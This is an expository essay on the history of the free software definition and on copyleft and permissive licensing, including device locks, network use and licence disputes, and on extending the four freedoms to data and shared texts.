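# Free software principles as a model for governing open information systems

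## What free software means and how the four freedoms came to be written

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to freedom rather than price, so a free program may cost money, and many programs that cost nothing do not qualify. The idea comes from Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who announced in 1983 that he would write a complete operating system, GNU, for anyone to use and pass on. By 1999 he and the Free Software Foundation (FSF), the charity he set up in 1985 to support the work, had reduced their demands to four freedoms. People have since applied these to encyclopedias, maps, databases and AI models. Some very large shared systems are based on the four freedoms or close variants of them, including Debian (a free operating system), Wikipedia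 and OpenStreetMap (a world map that anyone may edit).

The four freedoms list what a user may do with a copy of a program. They were not written to determine who should run a project, which causes much of the difficulty in using them as a model of governance.

### Source code, copyright and licences

Programmers write source code in a programming language, which Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, likens to English combined with algebra. Another program usually translates the source code into an executable, a long series of numbers that a computer runs efficiently but people find extremely hard to read. Someone who has only the executable can use the program but has little hope of understanding how it works, let alone changing it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the movement's official definition, therefore defines source code as the preferred form of the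 program for making changes and excludes deliberately scrambled source.

Copyright adds a legal barrier to the technical one. In most countries the author of a program holds copyright in it from the moment of writing, and by default nobody else may copy, change or distribute it. A licence is the author's permission to do some of those things, with any conditions the author attaches. Putting source code on a public website therefore does not make a program free, because without a licence visitors may do little more than read it.

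In *Free Software*, a speech at New York University, Stallman (2001) used recipes to explain to non-programmers why restrictions on copying and changing software bothered him. Cooks copy recipes for their friends, cut the salt, add mushrooms and pass on the altered version. He asked the audience to imagine recipes sealed in black boxes, with prison for anyone who made a copy.

### The printer

In the 1970s Stallman belonged to a group of programmers at the AI Lab who had written their own operating system and shared any part of it with anyone who asked. Around 1980 Xerox gave the lab a laser printer, a converted office copier that printed a page a second and jammed constantly. It stayed jammed because nobody was standing next to it, and people waited an hour or two for a printout. The programmers wanted the computer that ran the printer to send a message to everyone waiting, so that one of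 them would clear the jam. They couldn't add this feature because Xerox had supplied only the executable. Stallman later visited someone at Carnegie Mellon University who had the source code and asked for a copy. The man refused because he had signed a nondisclosure agreement, a promise to keep the code secret.

Self (2025), in *40 Years of Freedom*, treats the printer incident as the spark of the movement, but Stallman's 1983 writings emphasize other grievances. *Why Programs Should be Shared* (1983) complains that universities which had shared every useful program five years earlier now sold them. *The Road to GNU* (1983) focuses on a spin-off company that had hired away the lab's programmers. Stallman's later memoir, *The GNU Project*, identifies the company as Symbolics and dates the hiring to 1981. The next year, the lab's administrators chose a proprietary operating system for their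 new computer. All modern machines of the time came with such systems, and users had to sign a nondisclosure agreement even to get the executable. The printer incident had taught Stallman what it was like to be harmed by someone else's nondisclosure agreement. After the lab collapsed, he could not go on working without signing such agreements himself.

### The announcement of 27 September 1983

His solution was to write a new operating system. In *Initial Announcement*, Stallman (1983) told two online discussion groups that he would start that Thanksgiving on a system compatible with Unix, a widely used proprietary one. It would have a kernel (the core that runs everything else), an editor, a compiler and eventually games. He asked for money, machines and labour. His reason was the golden rule, which he took to mean that if he liked a program, he had to share it with other people who liked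 it. He said he could not in good conscience sign a nondisclosure agreement or a software licence agreement, though a licence later became the movement's main tool.

The announcement contained no list of freedoms and nothing explicit about a right to change the program. Stallman had not yet separated the two meanings of "free" when he wrote that he would "give it away free". In a footnote he added later, he called the wording careless because readers took it to mean that copies should always cost little or nothing.

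Work began in January 1984, when Stallman quit his job so that MIT could not claim to own the code. The GNU Project's *Overview of the GNU System* dates *The GNU Manifesto* to March 1985. The Manifesto appealed for help, reusing part of the announcement and adding a philosophical case for the project. Stallman made the same case in the FSF's newsletter the following February. He argued that everyone would get good system software "free, just like air", that programmers would stop wasting effort writing the same things twice, and that users who needed a change could make it themselves or hire anyone to make it, without depending on the one company that owned the source. This last argument already comes close to a freedom to modify.

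### From two freedoms to four

The first published definition of free software appeared in the Free Software Foundation's newsletter, *GNU's Bulletin, Volume 1 No. 1* (1986). It included two freedoms. You could copy a program and redistribute it to your neighbours, and you could change it, "so that you can control it instead of it controlling you", which required having the source code. Stallman did not mention running the program. He mentioned sharing a changed version a few lines later, as something GNU's users would be able to do.

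It is less clear when the third freedom was added than the official history suggests. In a footnote to its definition, the GNU Project dates three freedoms, numbered 1, 2 and 3, to "around 1990", and the Free Software Foundation repeats this on its history page. Self dates the three-freedom version to July 1996, and the Bulletins mostly support that date. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU's Bulletin, vol. 1 no. 12, January, 1992* (1992) and *January 1996 GNU's Bulletin* (1996) both still referred to "two specific freedoms". The next issue, *GNU's Bulletin, vol. 1 no. 21, July, 1996*, edited by Weisshaus, Chassell and Tower (1996), was the first to list three, adding the freedom to distribute a modified version.

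But the idea is older than that issue. On 11 September 1994, in a mailing-list argument about licences, Stallman's *What they can do with "their" software* (1994) listed three freedoms: users may help themselves by fixing and adapting software, help their friends by distributing copies, and help the community by passing improvements on. So he was using three freedoms at least 22 months before they appeared in the newsletter. He may well have been doing so in 1990 too. The Bulletins cannot rule that out, since the editors seem to have reused much the same paragraph from issue to issue. They do show that three freedoms did not become the FSF's standard published wording until mid-1996.

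The freedom to run the program was the last of the four to be added. Self dates the list of four, numbered from zero, to early 1999. Stallman's 1998 memoir also lists four freedoms, unnumbered and with running the program first, but he has since revised the online text, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording of that year. The numbering starts at zero because the GNU Project decided that running a program was more basic than the other freedoms and belonged at the top, but did not want to renumber the others.

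Accounts conflict on why freedom 0 had to be added. Self reports Stallman recalling that a lawyer made him see that the other three freedoms did not automatically include a right to run the program. In his 2001 speech, Stallman said that freedom 0 does follow from the other three because of the way copyright law works. Either way, writing it down removed the doubt, and it gave people who now want licences to forbid harmful uses an explicit freedom to oppose.

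### What each freedom protects

In the current definition a program is free if its users have all four of these:

- Freedom 0 is to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. Take it away and a licence can say "non-commercial use only", so that a charity which starts charging for its courses has to find other software.
- Freedom 1 is to study the program and change it so that it does what you want, which requires the source code. The lab with the jammed printer lacked this one.
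- Freedom 2 is to redistribute copies. The man at Carnegie Mellon had the source code on hand and had promised this freedom away, so his visitor left with nothing.
- Freedom 3 is to distribute copies of your modified versions. Suppose Xerox had let MIT patch its own printer software but not pass the patch on. Every other owner of the printer would have had to write the same jam alert again.

Stallman saw the value of freedom 3 once he released GNU Emacs, a text editor and the first part of GNU that people really wanted. Strangers mailed him so many bug fixes and new features that just making use of them all became a big job.

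The GNU Project has clarified the definition over the years, and several of these clarifications matter to anyone who runs a shared system. A free program must allow commercial use. Its developer may charge for copies, as Stallman did when he sold Emacs on tape for $150, but may not charge people for exercising the freedoms. A program is not free if its developer can revoke the freedoms from people who have done nothing wrong. Freedom 3 covers only your own modified version and, as the GNU Project spelled out in one revision, does not give you a right to take part in someone else's development project. A project's software can therefore be free even if the project rejects every change from outsiders or is controlled by one person.

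### Whoever controls the program

Stallman bases the four freedoms on an argument about power. He writes that freedom means having control over your own life. People carry out more and more of their lives with programs, so their freedom depends on controlling those programs. If users do not control a program, its developer controls them through it. Stallman thinks this power is unjust however well the developer behaves. He also thinks developers will be tempted to misuse it, as with Amazon's Kindle reader, which has a back door for erasing books.

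On this account, freedoms 0 and 1 give each user individual control, while freedoms 2 and 3 let a group of users exercise control together. Most people cannot program, so they depend heavily on this collective control. Stallman said in 2001 that many could learn enough for easy jobs and the rest could ask a friend who programs. That works for a jam alert, but much less well for a web browser with millions of lines of code, whose maintainers decide what the program does by reviewing changes and choosing which go in. A dissatisfied user of such a program can realistically hope to join or pay for a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of the existing one under its own leadership. This is less control than Stallman describes but still much more than users of a proprietary program have, and maintainers who know that users can leave have some reason to listen to them.

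Stallman himself stresses a second limit. When a website translates your text, the program runs on somebody else's server, and you can't see or change it. He calls this "service as a software substitute" and considers it as bad as proprietary software. Even if the operator runs only free programs, only the operator has the four freedoms.

The four freedoms do not oblige anyone to publish their software. In Stallman's view, someone who writes a program and uses it privately does no wrong to others, though they miss a chance to do good. He demands that every copy people hand over come with the four freedoms. The definition also lets users change a program for their own use without telling anyone. Before GNU, Stallman gave away the original Emacs on condition that people return all the extensions they made, an arrangement he called the "EMACS commune". A licence that required people to hand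 in private changes would not meet today's definition, although a licence may require them to release the source of versions they put into public use. A ministry can therefore run a heavily altered free program inside its own offices for years without releasing its changes.

### Free software and open source

People can want much the same software without accepting the moral argument, because shared source code seems to produce better programs. Open source developed around that position, though its rules came from Debian.

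The FSF sponsored Debian in its early days. Weisshaus and colleagues reported in the July 1996 Bulletin that the founder, Ian Murdock, had stepped down that March and that the new head did not want the sponsorship. Debian needed its own test for which programs could go into the system, and in 1997 it adopted the Debian Free Software Guidelines, drafted mainly by Bruce Perens, then its leader. The guidelines are a checklist for judging licences, whereas the four freedoms describe what a user may do. A licence must allow redistribution and modified versions, for instance. It also may not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour, a rule that is Debian's counterpart to freedom 0.

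Early in 1998 Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its web browser. A group of developers saw a chance to interest businesses in free software and wanted a name that did not make executives think of giveaways, so they chose "open source". Perens removed the references to Debian from the Debian guidelines and published them, otherwise almost unchanged, as the Open Source Definition. He and Eric Raymond, another programmer, founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to maintain it.

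Given that ancestry, the two definitions unsurprisingly cover nearly the same programs, as the GNU Project accepts. The camps differ in their reasons for supporting this software. Stallman told his 2001 audience that the open source movement cites only practical benefits and denies that people are entitled to share and change software. That is an ungenerous description of his rivals, but open source advocates did set out to argue on practical grounds, and they had a case. Stallman himself cited tests from the early 1990s that fed random data to comparable sets of utility programs and counted the crashes and hangs. The GNU versions were the most reliable.

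The difference matters when the free program is the worse one. A company that chose it for reliability then has a good reason to switch. In the 1980s, Stallman and his allies assumed that free software might well be inferior, and intended to use it anyway. The difference also matters for locked devices, products that contain free code but block any version the owner has modified. The GNU Project holds that the executables in such a product are not free, even if their source code is. The Open Source Definition tests licences, so the same software may still meet it.

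Both camps accept two broad kinds of licence, permissive and copyleft. A permissive licence lets others put changed versions under restrictive terms. A copyleft licence requires anyone who shares copies or changed versions to pass on the same freedoms. The GNU Project prefers copyleft but regards both as ethical.

### How an AI model is made

All these definitions assume that a work has source code. AI models are made differently. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a big model has billions of them or more. Developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. They collect training data, such as web pages, books and program code, and write training code that runs the model on it. During training, a language model predicts the next fragment of a text. The training code compares the prediction with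 what came next and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a great many such steps, the developers save the weights to a file, which a separate, much simpler program can load to run the model.

Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make a general model answer medical questions in Portuguese. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer can do it without the original training data. Weights are therefore a better starting point for changes than an executable, but as with an executable, a person who opens the file sees only numbers. A developer who wants to find out what the model learned from, or to retrain it without some of that material, also needs the training data and the training code.

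## Choosing a licence that keeps software free

Ordinary programs are an easier place to start than AI models, because their licensing rules are decades old and courts have tested some of them, while developers and lawyers still disagree about what a licence for an AI model should cover. Every free licence gives the four freedoms to people who get the work directly from its author. A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on those freedoms, whereas a permissive licence lets them withhold them.

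### How copyleft works

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known copyleft licence. Stallman wrote the first version in 1989, and the FSF issued version 2 in 1991 and version 3 in 2007. By default, copyright bans others from copying, changing or distributing a program. If Ana writes a photo program and releases it under the GPL, others may do all three, but only on certain conditions.

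Ben can download and run Ana's program without accepting the licence. But he needs her permission to add a red-eye filter and sell the result to Carla, and the GPL is the only permission he has. He must license the whole changed program to Carla under the GPL, including his filter, and let her have the source code. He may not demand royalties from her or add restrictions of his own. Carla automatically receives her licence for Ana's code from Ana, so Ben can't revoke it.

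If Ben refuses to hand over the source code, his permission ends and any further copies he makes infringe Ana's copyright, but Carla keeps her rights. It would not help Ben to say he never agreed to the GPL, because without the GPL he never had permission.

Version 3 includes a procedure for getting the permission back, which version 2 lacks. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0* (2007), a related licence with almost the same text, includes the same procedure. If Ben stops the violation, he regains his permission provisionally, and permanently if Ana does not notify him within 60 days. If she does notify him and it is his first offence, he has 30 days to correct the violation.

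The GPL's conditions do not bind Ana, because she needs no licence for her own code. She can also sell it on proprietary terms or drop the GPL for later versions, as several companies have done with their programs, but the copies she has already released stay free.

### What Ben has to hand over

Version 2 doesn't let Ben comply by giving Carla source code that nobody can work with. The Free Software Foundation's *The GNU General Public License* contains the same test as the GNU Project's definition: source code is "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Scrambled code fails this test, and so does tool-generated code if Ben makes his own changes in the tool's input. He must also supply the scripts that control compilation and installation, since a large program can be very hard to build without them.

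Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), a seller owes the source code mainly to people who receive the program. Version 2 lets the seller enclose either the source code or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to any third party for the cost of copying. Version 3 limits the offer to people who have the executable, but extends it beyond three years if the seller still provides spare parts or support for that model. Anyone who receives the source code may publish it, so a company can't count on keeping its changes private once it sells the modified program.

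The duty also does not extend to separate programs distributed with the free one. If Ben sells a memory card that holds Ana's program and an unrelated game, the game can stay proprietary. Under version 3, this depends on whether the pieces combine to form a larger program, which is easy to judge for a game but much harder for a proprietary module that constantly exchanges data with the free program.

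### Devices that refuse changed software

A manufacturer can provide all the source code for a device and still lock it. A locked device checks at startup whether its software carries a digital signature made with the manufacturer's secret key, and it will not run software without one. Programmers call this "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder.

Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, reports that most developers think version 2 allows manufacturers to stop owners from running changed software on their devices. Even the GNU Project, which criticizes the practice, does not call it a violation. In December 2025, a Californian judge reached much the same conclusion in a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio, brought by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that enforces copyleft licences. Vizio's televisions run Linux, a kernel licensed under version 2.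 According to the ruling, quoted in heise online's *TV Software*, Vizio must supply source code that people can revise for use elsewhere. It does not have to let owners reinstall changed software on their televisions and ensure that the televisions still work properly.

Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant. It said it had never asked for televisions to keep all their functions after their software is changed, and it still holds that Vizio owes its customers the installation scripts. Corbet thinks the truth is more nuanced. Conservancy's complaint describes benefits such as removing the software that tracks viewers, which owners can get only by installing and running a changed version.

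Version 3 closes the gap for consumer goods. A company that sells or rents out a household product with GPL software in it must also supply the "Installation Information", meaning any keys, codes and instructions an owner needs to install and run a changed version. The company may not make the device fail merely because someone changed the software. It also gives up any legal power to forbid its customers to break a digital lock to exercise their rights under the licence.

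This rule has limits. The manufacturer doesn't have to support or guarantee a device that its owner has altered, and a network may shut out a device whose altered software disrupts it. If the program sits in a chip that even the manufacturer can't rewrite, there is nothing to supply. The rule doesn't cover equipment with only industrial uses.

Linux has stayed on version 2 of the GPL. Linus Torvalds, who leads its development, thinks the freedom extends only to the software. Corbet defends the outcome, arguing that much of the industry around Linux might have switched to another kernel if it had moved to version 3, and that a kernel can't give people freedom if nobody uses it. Nobody can test this, but companies pay for a lot of Linux development, and they had other kernels to choose from.

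In the discussion under Corbet's article, an engineer who has worked on potentially dangerous products raised a separate concern about safety. She doubted that owners would test their changes as thoroughly as the manufacturer had, and suggested dividing such products into a safety-critical part that needs a secret key and an open part that does not. Another reader said that Sophos, a security company, publishes the build system for its wireless access points, without the proprietary code, together with a signing key. An owner who connects a cable to the device can switch on a developer mode that accepts software signed with that key. If someone switches on this mode on a unit with the original software, the control panel may flag the unit as insecure. For televisions and routers, a design like this would meet most of the objections to version 3.

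Owners have also been finding technical ways around the locks. Gingerich (2026), in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, describes a growing number of devices that people have opened up with the help of AI language models. For example, developers used one to work out the update format of a Zyxel network switch. Installing OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers and similar equipment, on that switch used to require modifying the hardware but now takes a couple of minutes. However, this approach depends on somebody breaking the lock on each device model, and other manufacturers can build locks that are harder to break.

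### Programs that stay on a server

The GPL requires people to share a program's source code only when they give someone a copy of the program. A company that runs a modified version on its own server doesn't have to share the source, however many people use the program through their browsers. Under version 3's explicit terms, using a program over a network without receiving a copy does not count as distribution. A company could therefore improve Ana's photo program for ten years and build a business on it without showing anyone the resulting source code.

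Section 13 of the Affero GPL, which the FSF published in November 2007, adds a duty for this case. *Reading AGPL* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the section in full. Someone who modifies the program must prominently offer its source code, free of charge, to "all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network". The offer must cover the modified version they are using, so the company can't just link to Ana's original. If the company runs Ana's program unmodified, section 13 does not apply. The section also covers only versions that support such remote interaction, which leaves some room for argument about a program that runs several layers behind a website.

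Stallman objects to "service as a software substitute" for reasons beyond missing source code. His essay *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* (2010) distinguishes activities that inherently involve other people from computing that is entirely your own. Editing a Wikipedia article is part of a joint project, and nobody could reasonably expect to control all of it alone. Touching up your holiday photos is your own computing, because you could do it on your own computer with your own copy of a program. If you use a website instead, you have to send your photos to the operator, who then has what spyware would have collected. The operator can also change the program at any time without asking you, which Stallman compares to a back door. He regards both problems as built into the arrangement, even if the operator is honest. His remedy is to do your own computing with a free program on a machine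 you control.

The Affero GPL does not give the user that control, as Stallman acknowledges. A visitor to an Affero-licensed photo site can download the source code, study it and set up her own site, but she can't change the copy that handles her photos. She may also be unable to afford the servers for her own site. The licence gives her no way to check that the server runs the published code, and no right to get her albums out in a usable form. Section 13 is worth more to Ana, who can see and use the company's improvements, and to anyone who wants to start a competing service. An operator of an open information system who cares about its users has to promise them exports of their data and a say in changes outside the licence.

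### One photo program under four licences

Suppose a firm adds a haze-removal filter to a free photo program. It could use the changed program internally, sell it inside a consumer camera, or run it as a website where people upload pictures. The table shows what the firm must do in each case, with the MIT License representing permissive licences.

| Licence | Internal use | Sold in a camera | Run as a website |
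| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | Nothing | The copyright notice and the licence text | Nothing |
| GPL 2 | Nothing | Source code of the changed program, with build and installation scripts, under GPL 2 | Nothing |
| GPL 3 | Nothing | Source code under GPL 3, plus the keys and instructions needed to install changed versions | Nothing |
| Affero GPL 3 | Nothing if staff run it on their own computers; an offer of source code to staff who use it over a network | As GPL 3, plus an offer of source code to anyone who uses the camera's program over a network | A prominent offer of the changed source code to every user, free of charge |

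The GPL gives a website's users no more rights than the MIT License does, except over code the site sends to their browsers. Users receive copies of that code, so the GPL's usual requirements apply to it. A project whose program will mostly run on servers therefore gains little from copyleft unless it chooses the Affero GPL.

Under GPL 3 and the Affero GPL, a firm that changes a program for internal use may give it to a contractor to improve, or to a hosting company to run, without licensing its own additions to them. The contractor or hosting company must work exclusively on the firm's behalf and keep no copies of the firm's material for other purposes. The Affero entry for internal use is based on the wording of section 13, which makes no exception for employees.

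In the camera, the duty covers the photo program and any code the firm has combined with it into a single program. If the autofocus software is separate, it can stay secret. A firm that wants to keep the haze filter secret has to choose an MIT-licensed photo program, buy a different licence from the copyright holders, or write the filter as a separate program, with the risk that a court won't consider it separate.

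### Who can go to court

Until 2008 it was unclear in the United States whether someone who broke the terms of a free licence infringed copyright or only broke a promise. A court can order an infringer to stop copying, but for a broken promise it usually awards money to cover the loss. An author who gives a program away may struggle to show any loss.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that copying free software without meeting its licence's conditions can infringe copyright. Robert Jacobsen led a project that wrote free software for controlling model trains and released it under the Artistic License, an open source licence. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. The trial court thought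 that Jacobsen had at most a contract claim. The appeals court disagreed because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, which made those terms conditions on the permission itself. It added that authors can have real economic interests in such terms even when they charge nothing. The GPL also makes permission conditional on meeting its terms, so the court's reasoning supports it too.

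This leaves enforcement to the copyright holders, many of whom have neither the time nor the money. The owner of a television with GPL software in it can't sue for infringement of someone else's copyright. Since October 2021, Conservancy has been trying to get around this by suing Vizio as a customer, for breach of contract. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Linux's developers and Vizio, made partly for the benefit of people who buy the devices. SonarSource's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* illustrates the principle with a baker who is paid to deliver a cake to the customer's mother. If the cake never arrives, the mother can sue the baker.

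In case this argument fails, Conservancy also claims that a menu on the television offered the source code on request, and that a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through Vizio's customer support. Conservancy is still waiting for the code. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* reports six failed attempts by Vizio to supply it.

The court has not yet decided either point. In *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025), Conservancy announced that the judge was leaning towards ruling that Vizio owed it the source code. But *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, a briefing for companies by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the judge ruled in February 2026 that a jury must resolve the disputed facts, including the intent behind the licence and who had asked Vizio for the code and when. The trial was set for 10 August 2026, but Conservancy's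 page on the case now gives the date as "late 2026". If Conservancy wins, it will probably want an order to release the code more than money, since financial harm would be hard to prove. The trial may also show how much proprietary code in linked modules counts as part of the source code.

A victory could let any buyer in California demand source code, whereas today a company mostly needs to worry about a few active copyright holders. Because of the December ruling, it would not give those buyers a television that accepts changed software. A buyer in Germany has already got further. Conservancy paid for a customer's suit against the router maker AVM, and reported in *SFC-funded lawsuit gets software repair and reinstall for users of AVM routers* (2025) that the suit secured the ability to repair and reinstall the router's software and that AVM chose not to appeal.

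### Extra terms in the licence file

Users cannot always tell from a licence's name what terms they are getting. OnlyOffice is an office suite under the Affero GPL, but its developer, Ascensio System, added terms of its own. One requires anyone who distributes the program to keep the original product logo, and another denies them any rights to Ascensio's trademarks. In spring 2026 a group of European companies, including Nextcloud and IONOS, launched a fork called Euro-Office without the logo. Ascensio then posted a formal notice accusing them of breaching the licence.

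Section 7 of the Affero GPL, like that of GPL 3, lets authors add a few kinds of restriction for their own material, such as requiring others to preserve "reasonable legal notices or author attributions" or withholding trademark rights. Any restriction not on the list is a "further restriction", and a recipient who finds one in the program's notices may remove it. Whether Euro-Office is lawful therefore depends largely on whether a product logo counts as a legal notice or attribution.

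Nextcloud's *Euro-Office* cites the FSF's view that it is neither. Nextcloud kept a warranty disclaimer that Ascensio had added, which the list allows, but removed the logo requirement, arguing that the two terms together would oblige it to display something it has no right to use. Kühn (2026), in *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware*, agrees. He helped draft the Affero GPL and recalls that the drafters checked these two items for strange interactions. He has offered to testify for Nextcloud if the dispute goes to court, so he is not neutral. In heise online's *‘Euro-Office’*, OnlyOffice's lawyer replies that calling the conditions unenforceable does not change their legal nature. Westerik (2026), a Dutch lawyer, finds the question difficult because Ascensio relies on two additions that the licence explicitly permits. The company behind SugarCRM, a program for managing customer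 contacts, used the same section years ago to make others keep its "Powered by" logo.

On the wording alone, Nextcloud seems to me to have the better argument about the logo, but an American trial court has already refused to let users remove an added term. The database company Neo4j had combined the Affero GPL with the Commons Clause, a term that forbids selling the software, and the makers of a fork took the clause out. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* reports that the court held that the removal right covers only restrictions added by later distributors, not by the original licensor. The ruling has some logic, because the original author owns the copyright and may offer any terms. But on this reading the removal right adds little, since the ban on further restrictions already applied to later distributors, and Kühn says that the drafters added the removal right precisely to deal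 with original authors who contradict themselves. The parties later dropped the case, so no appeals court has ruled on it.

Anyone who judges a system by its licence should therefore read every notice in the source files as well as the licence's name. Someone setting up a system can avoid the problem by using a standard licence unchanged and protecting the project's name through trademark law. Developers who fork the project then have to rename it, but have nothing else to dispute.

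### The case for permissive licences

Many developers choose the MIT License or a similar one to avoid these duties and disputes. It is short enough to read in a minute. Code released under it can go into almost any other program, whereas two copyleft licences may each require the combined work to carry only its own terms. Companies can adopt the code without asking their lawyers where one program ends and another begins. Supporters also point out that companies often contribute changes voluntarily, because it is expensive to maintain a private version and update it every time the public one changes.

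Developers appear to have moved away from copyleft licences. *GNU General Public License*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that use of the GPL has declined steadily since the 2010s, partly because people think it holds back growth and commercial use. Such trends are weak evidence of how much people rely on copyleft software, since a count of projects gives a ten-line utility the same weight as Linux.

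Copyleft advocates reply that code can be widely used without its users being free. In *Free as in Commons*, hellekin gives the example of Apple, which built Mac OS X partly on BSD, a family of Unix systems under permissive licences. The BSD developers can't use most of what Apple built on top, and Apple's customers can't change it. hellekin adds that the system would have remained free if Apple had based it on GNU. That is true only if Apple would have accepted the GPL's terms for its main product, which I doubt.

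Apple's compilers show both effects. NeXT, the company whose system became Mac OS X, extended the GNU compiler to handle Objective-C and wanted to keep the extension proprietary. Stallman relates that the FSF's lawyer said the GPL did not allow this, so NeXT released the code. Copyleft thus produced free software that would not otherwise have existed. Years later, after the GNU compiler moved to version 3 of the GPL, Apple stopped taking new releases and funded LLVM, a permissively licensed competitor. LLVM is also very good free software, but its licence lets others build proprietary compilers from it, and some do.

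Copyleft works best when the code is valuable enough that a company will accept the terms rather than write its own. Stallman has made exceptions to copyleft where this is not the case. In 2001 he supported a permissive licence for the software behind Ogg Vorbis, a free audio format, because getting manufacturers to adopt the format in place of the patented MP3 mattered more than keeping every player's code free. The same reasoning applies to a small library or a reference implementation of a new standard. The GPL protects users of a large program that competitors would otherwise take over and make proprietary. If those competitors would run the program as a service, its users need the Affero GPL.

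## Applying the freedoms to data and shared texts

Copyleft works because nobody may copy a program without its author's permission. Much data needs no such permission, since copyright covers how someone expresses facts but not the facts. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher could take names, towns and telephone numbers from another company's directory, because listing them alphabetically involved no creativity. A volunteer who records the opening hours of every pharmacy in Ohio therefore owns very little that a licence could attach conditions to.

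Since 1996, the European Union has given a separate database right to anyone who invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data. For 15 years, the holder can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the database, even if copyright doesn't apply. A file that is free to copy in one country may therefore be protected in another.

Shared data and texts have many more authors than most programs. Hundreds of thousands of people may each hold rights in a few sentences or map details, often under pseudonyms, and many no longer contribute. The data may also describe people who never contributed to it. A hospital can't sign away a patient's rights by choosing a licence for a dataset that includes her records.

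People use data differently from texts. Open Data Commons, a project that publishes licences for databases, points out that people constantly recombine data, much as programmers recombine code. A share-alike licence for data therefore has to specify which uses create a changed version.

### Works that need all four freedoms

Stallman does not think every published work should carry the four freedoms. In 2012 *The Guardian* paraphrased him as saying that art should not be free. In *Correcting The Guardian's paraphrase* (2012), he replied that he merely doesn't insist that art be free, and that whether a work should be free depends on its purpose.

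Richard Stallman insists on all four freedoms for works that do a practical job, including recipes, reference works, textbooks and fonts. He argues that people who use a work to do a job should control that job, so they must be free to change the work and publish their versions, even commercially. Encyclopedias and street maps clearly belong in this category.

For works that show what somebody thought or saw, Stallman asks only that people be free to share exact copies noncommercially. MIT's *In the Age of Computer Networks*, the transcript of his 2001 speech, lists memoirs, essays, scientific papers and catalogues of goods for sale as examples. He argues that publishing an altered version of such a work misrepresents its author.

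Richard Stallman found it harder to decide whether people should be free to modify art. In a speech, he weighed the artist's vision against the folk process, in which one person after another improves a song, and noted that Shakespeare took plots from other people's plays. By 2012 he had settled on a ten-year copyright. Under his proposal, anyone could share exact copies noncommercially during those ten years and publish modified versions afterwards.

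Techdirt's *Free As In Freedom* (2011) criticizes Stallman for applying this policy to his own writing. He refused to let someone use material from one of his books in a new work, although that person did not intend to attribute to him anything he had not said. The criticism seems fair, because a licence can deal with misrepresentation by requiring people to label their changes. The boundary is also blurred, since a scientific paper reports what its authors believe, but other researchers use its tables and methods to do a job.

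### Two definitions for works other than software

Two definitions extend the four freedoms to other works without Stallman's distinctions. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a British charity, began drafting the Open Definition in 2005. Another group launched the Definition of Free Cultural Works in 2006. It has an equivalent text, the *Libre Cultural Works Definition*, which avoids the ambiguous word "free". The table compares version 1.1 of that definition with the clauses in the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Open Definition Development*.

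| Free software | Free Cultural Works | Open Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom 0: run the program for any purpose | Use and perform the work, with no exception for political or religious reasons | Use for any purpose, with no discrimination against persons, groups or fields |
| Freedom 1: study and change it | Study the work and apply what you learn; changes come under the last freedom | Make modified versions; no separate clause on study |
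| Freedom 2: share copies | Share or sell copies, with no limit on quantity, place or recipient | Share or sell copies, alone or in a collection, and use any part separately |
| Freedom 3: share changed versions | Distribute derivative works, whatever their purpose | Distribute derivative works under the original terms |
| Source code is necessary | Underlying source data should come with the work, under the same conditions | The work must be complete and easy for a computer to process; a licence may also require source |
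| Sellers may charge any price for a copy | Copies may be sold or given away | Access must cost no more than a reasonable one-time reproduction fee |

Both definitions accept licences that require attribution or share-alike. The Open Knowledge Foundation called their principles "almost entirely identical" when the other group released the first stable version of its definition. That is true of their requirements for the licence, but they differ more in what they require of the licensed work.

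Suppose a city's statistics office publishes average rents by district, calculated from 20,000 tenants' returns. The table can meet the Open Definition if it is complete, in an open format and under an open licence. Under the Definition of Free Cultural Works, the office should also publish the returns behind the averages. It can't do that without compromising the tenants' privacy, so on a strict reading the table is not a free cultural work, even under an open licence. The same problem arises with AI models, whose developers disagree about whether training data is part of the source.

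The Open Definition is stricter about price than the free software definition. A dataset available only for $150, the price of Stallman's Emacs tapes, would not qualify as open unless copying it cost that much. The Open Definition also explicitly gives users the right to use part of a work separately, which matters to someone who needs only one town from a map of the world.

The Open Knowledge Foundation last revised the Open Definition in 2015. In November 2025, at a symposium in Rio de Janeiro, it proposed a worldwide process for writing a third version. The session description, *A process for Open Definition v3* (OFA Symposium, 2025), lists AI and the concentration of cloud computing among the reasons.

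### How Wikipedia changed its licence

Wikipedia started in 2001 under the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL), which the FSF had written for software manuals. The GFDL requires anyone who distributes copies to include the full licence, so a teacher handing out one short article must attach several extra pages. Many other authors had meanwhile chosen the Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA) from Creative Commons, a US charity that publishes ready-made licences. Both licences are copyleft, and each required a combined text to carry its own terms. An editor therefore could not paste a paragraph from a CC BY-SA travel guide into a Wikipedia article, although the contributors to both had meant their work to be shared.

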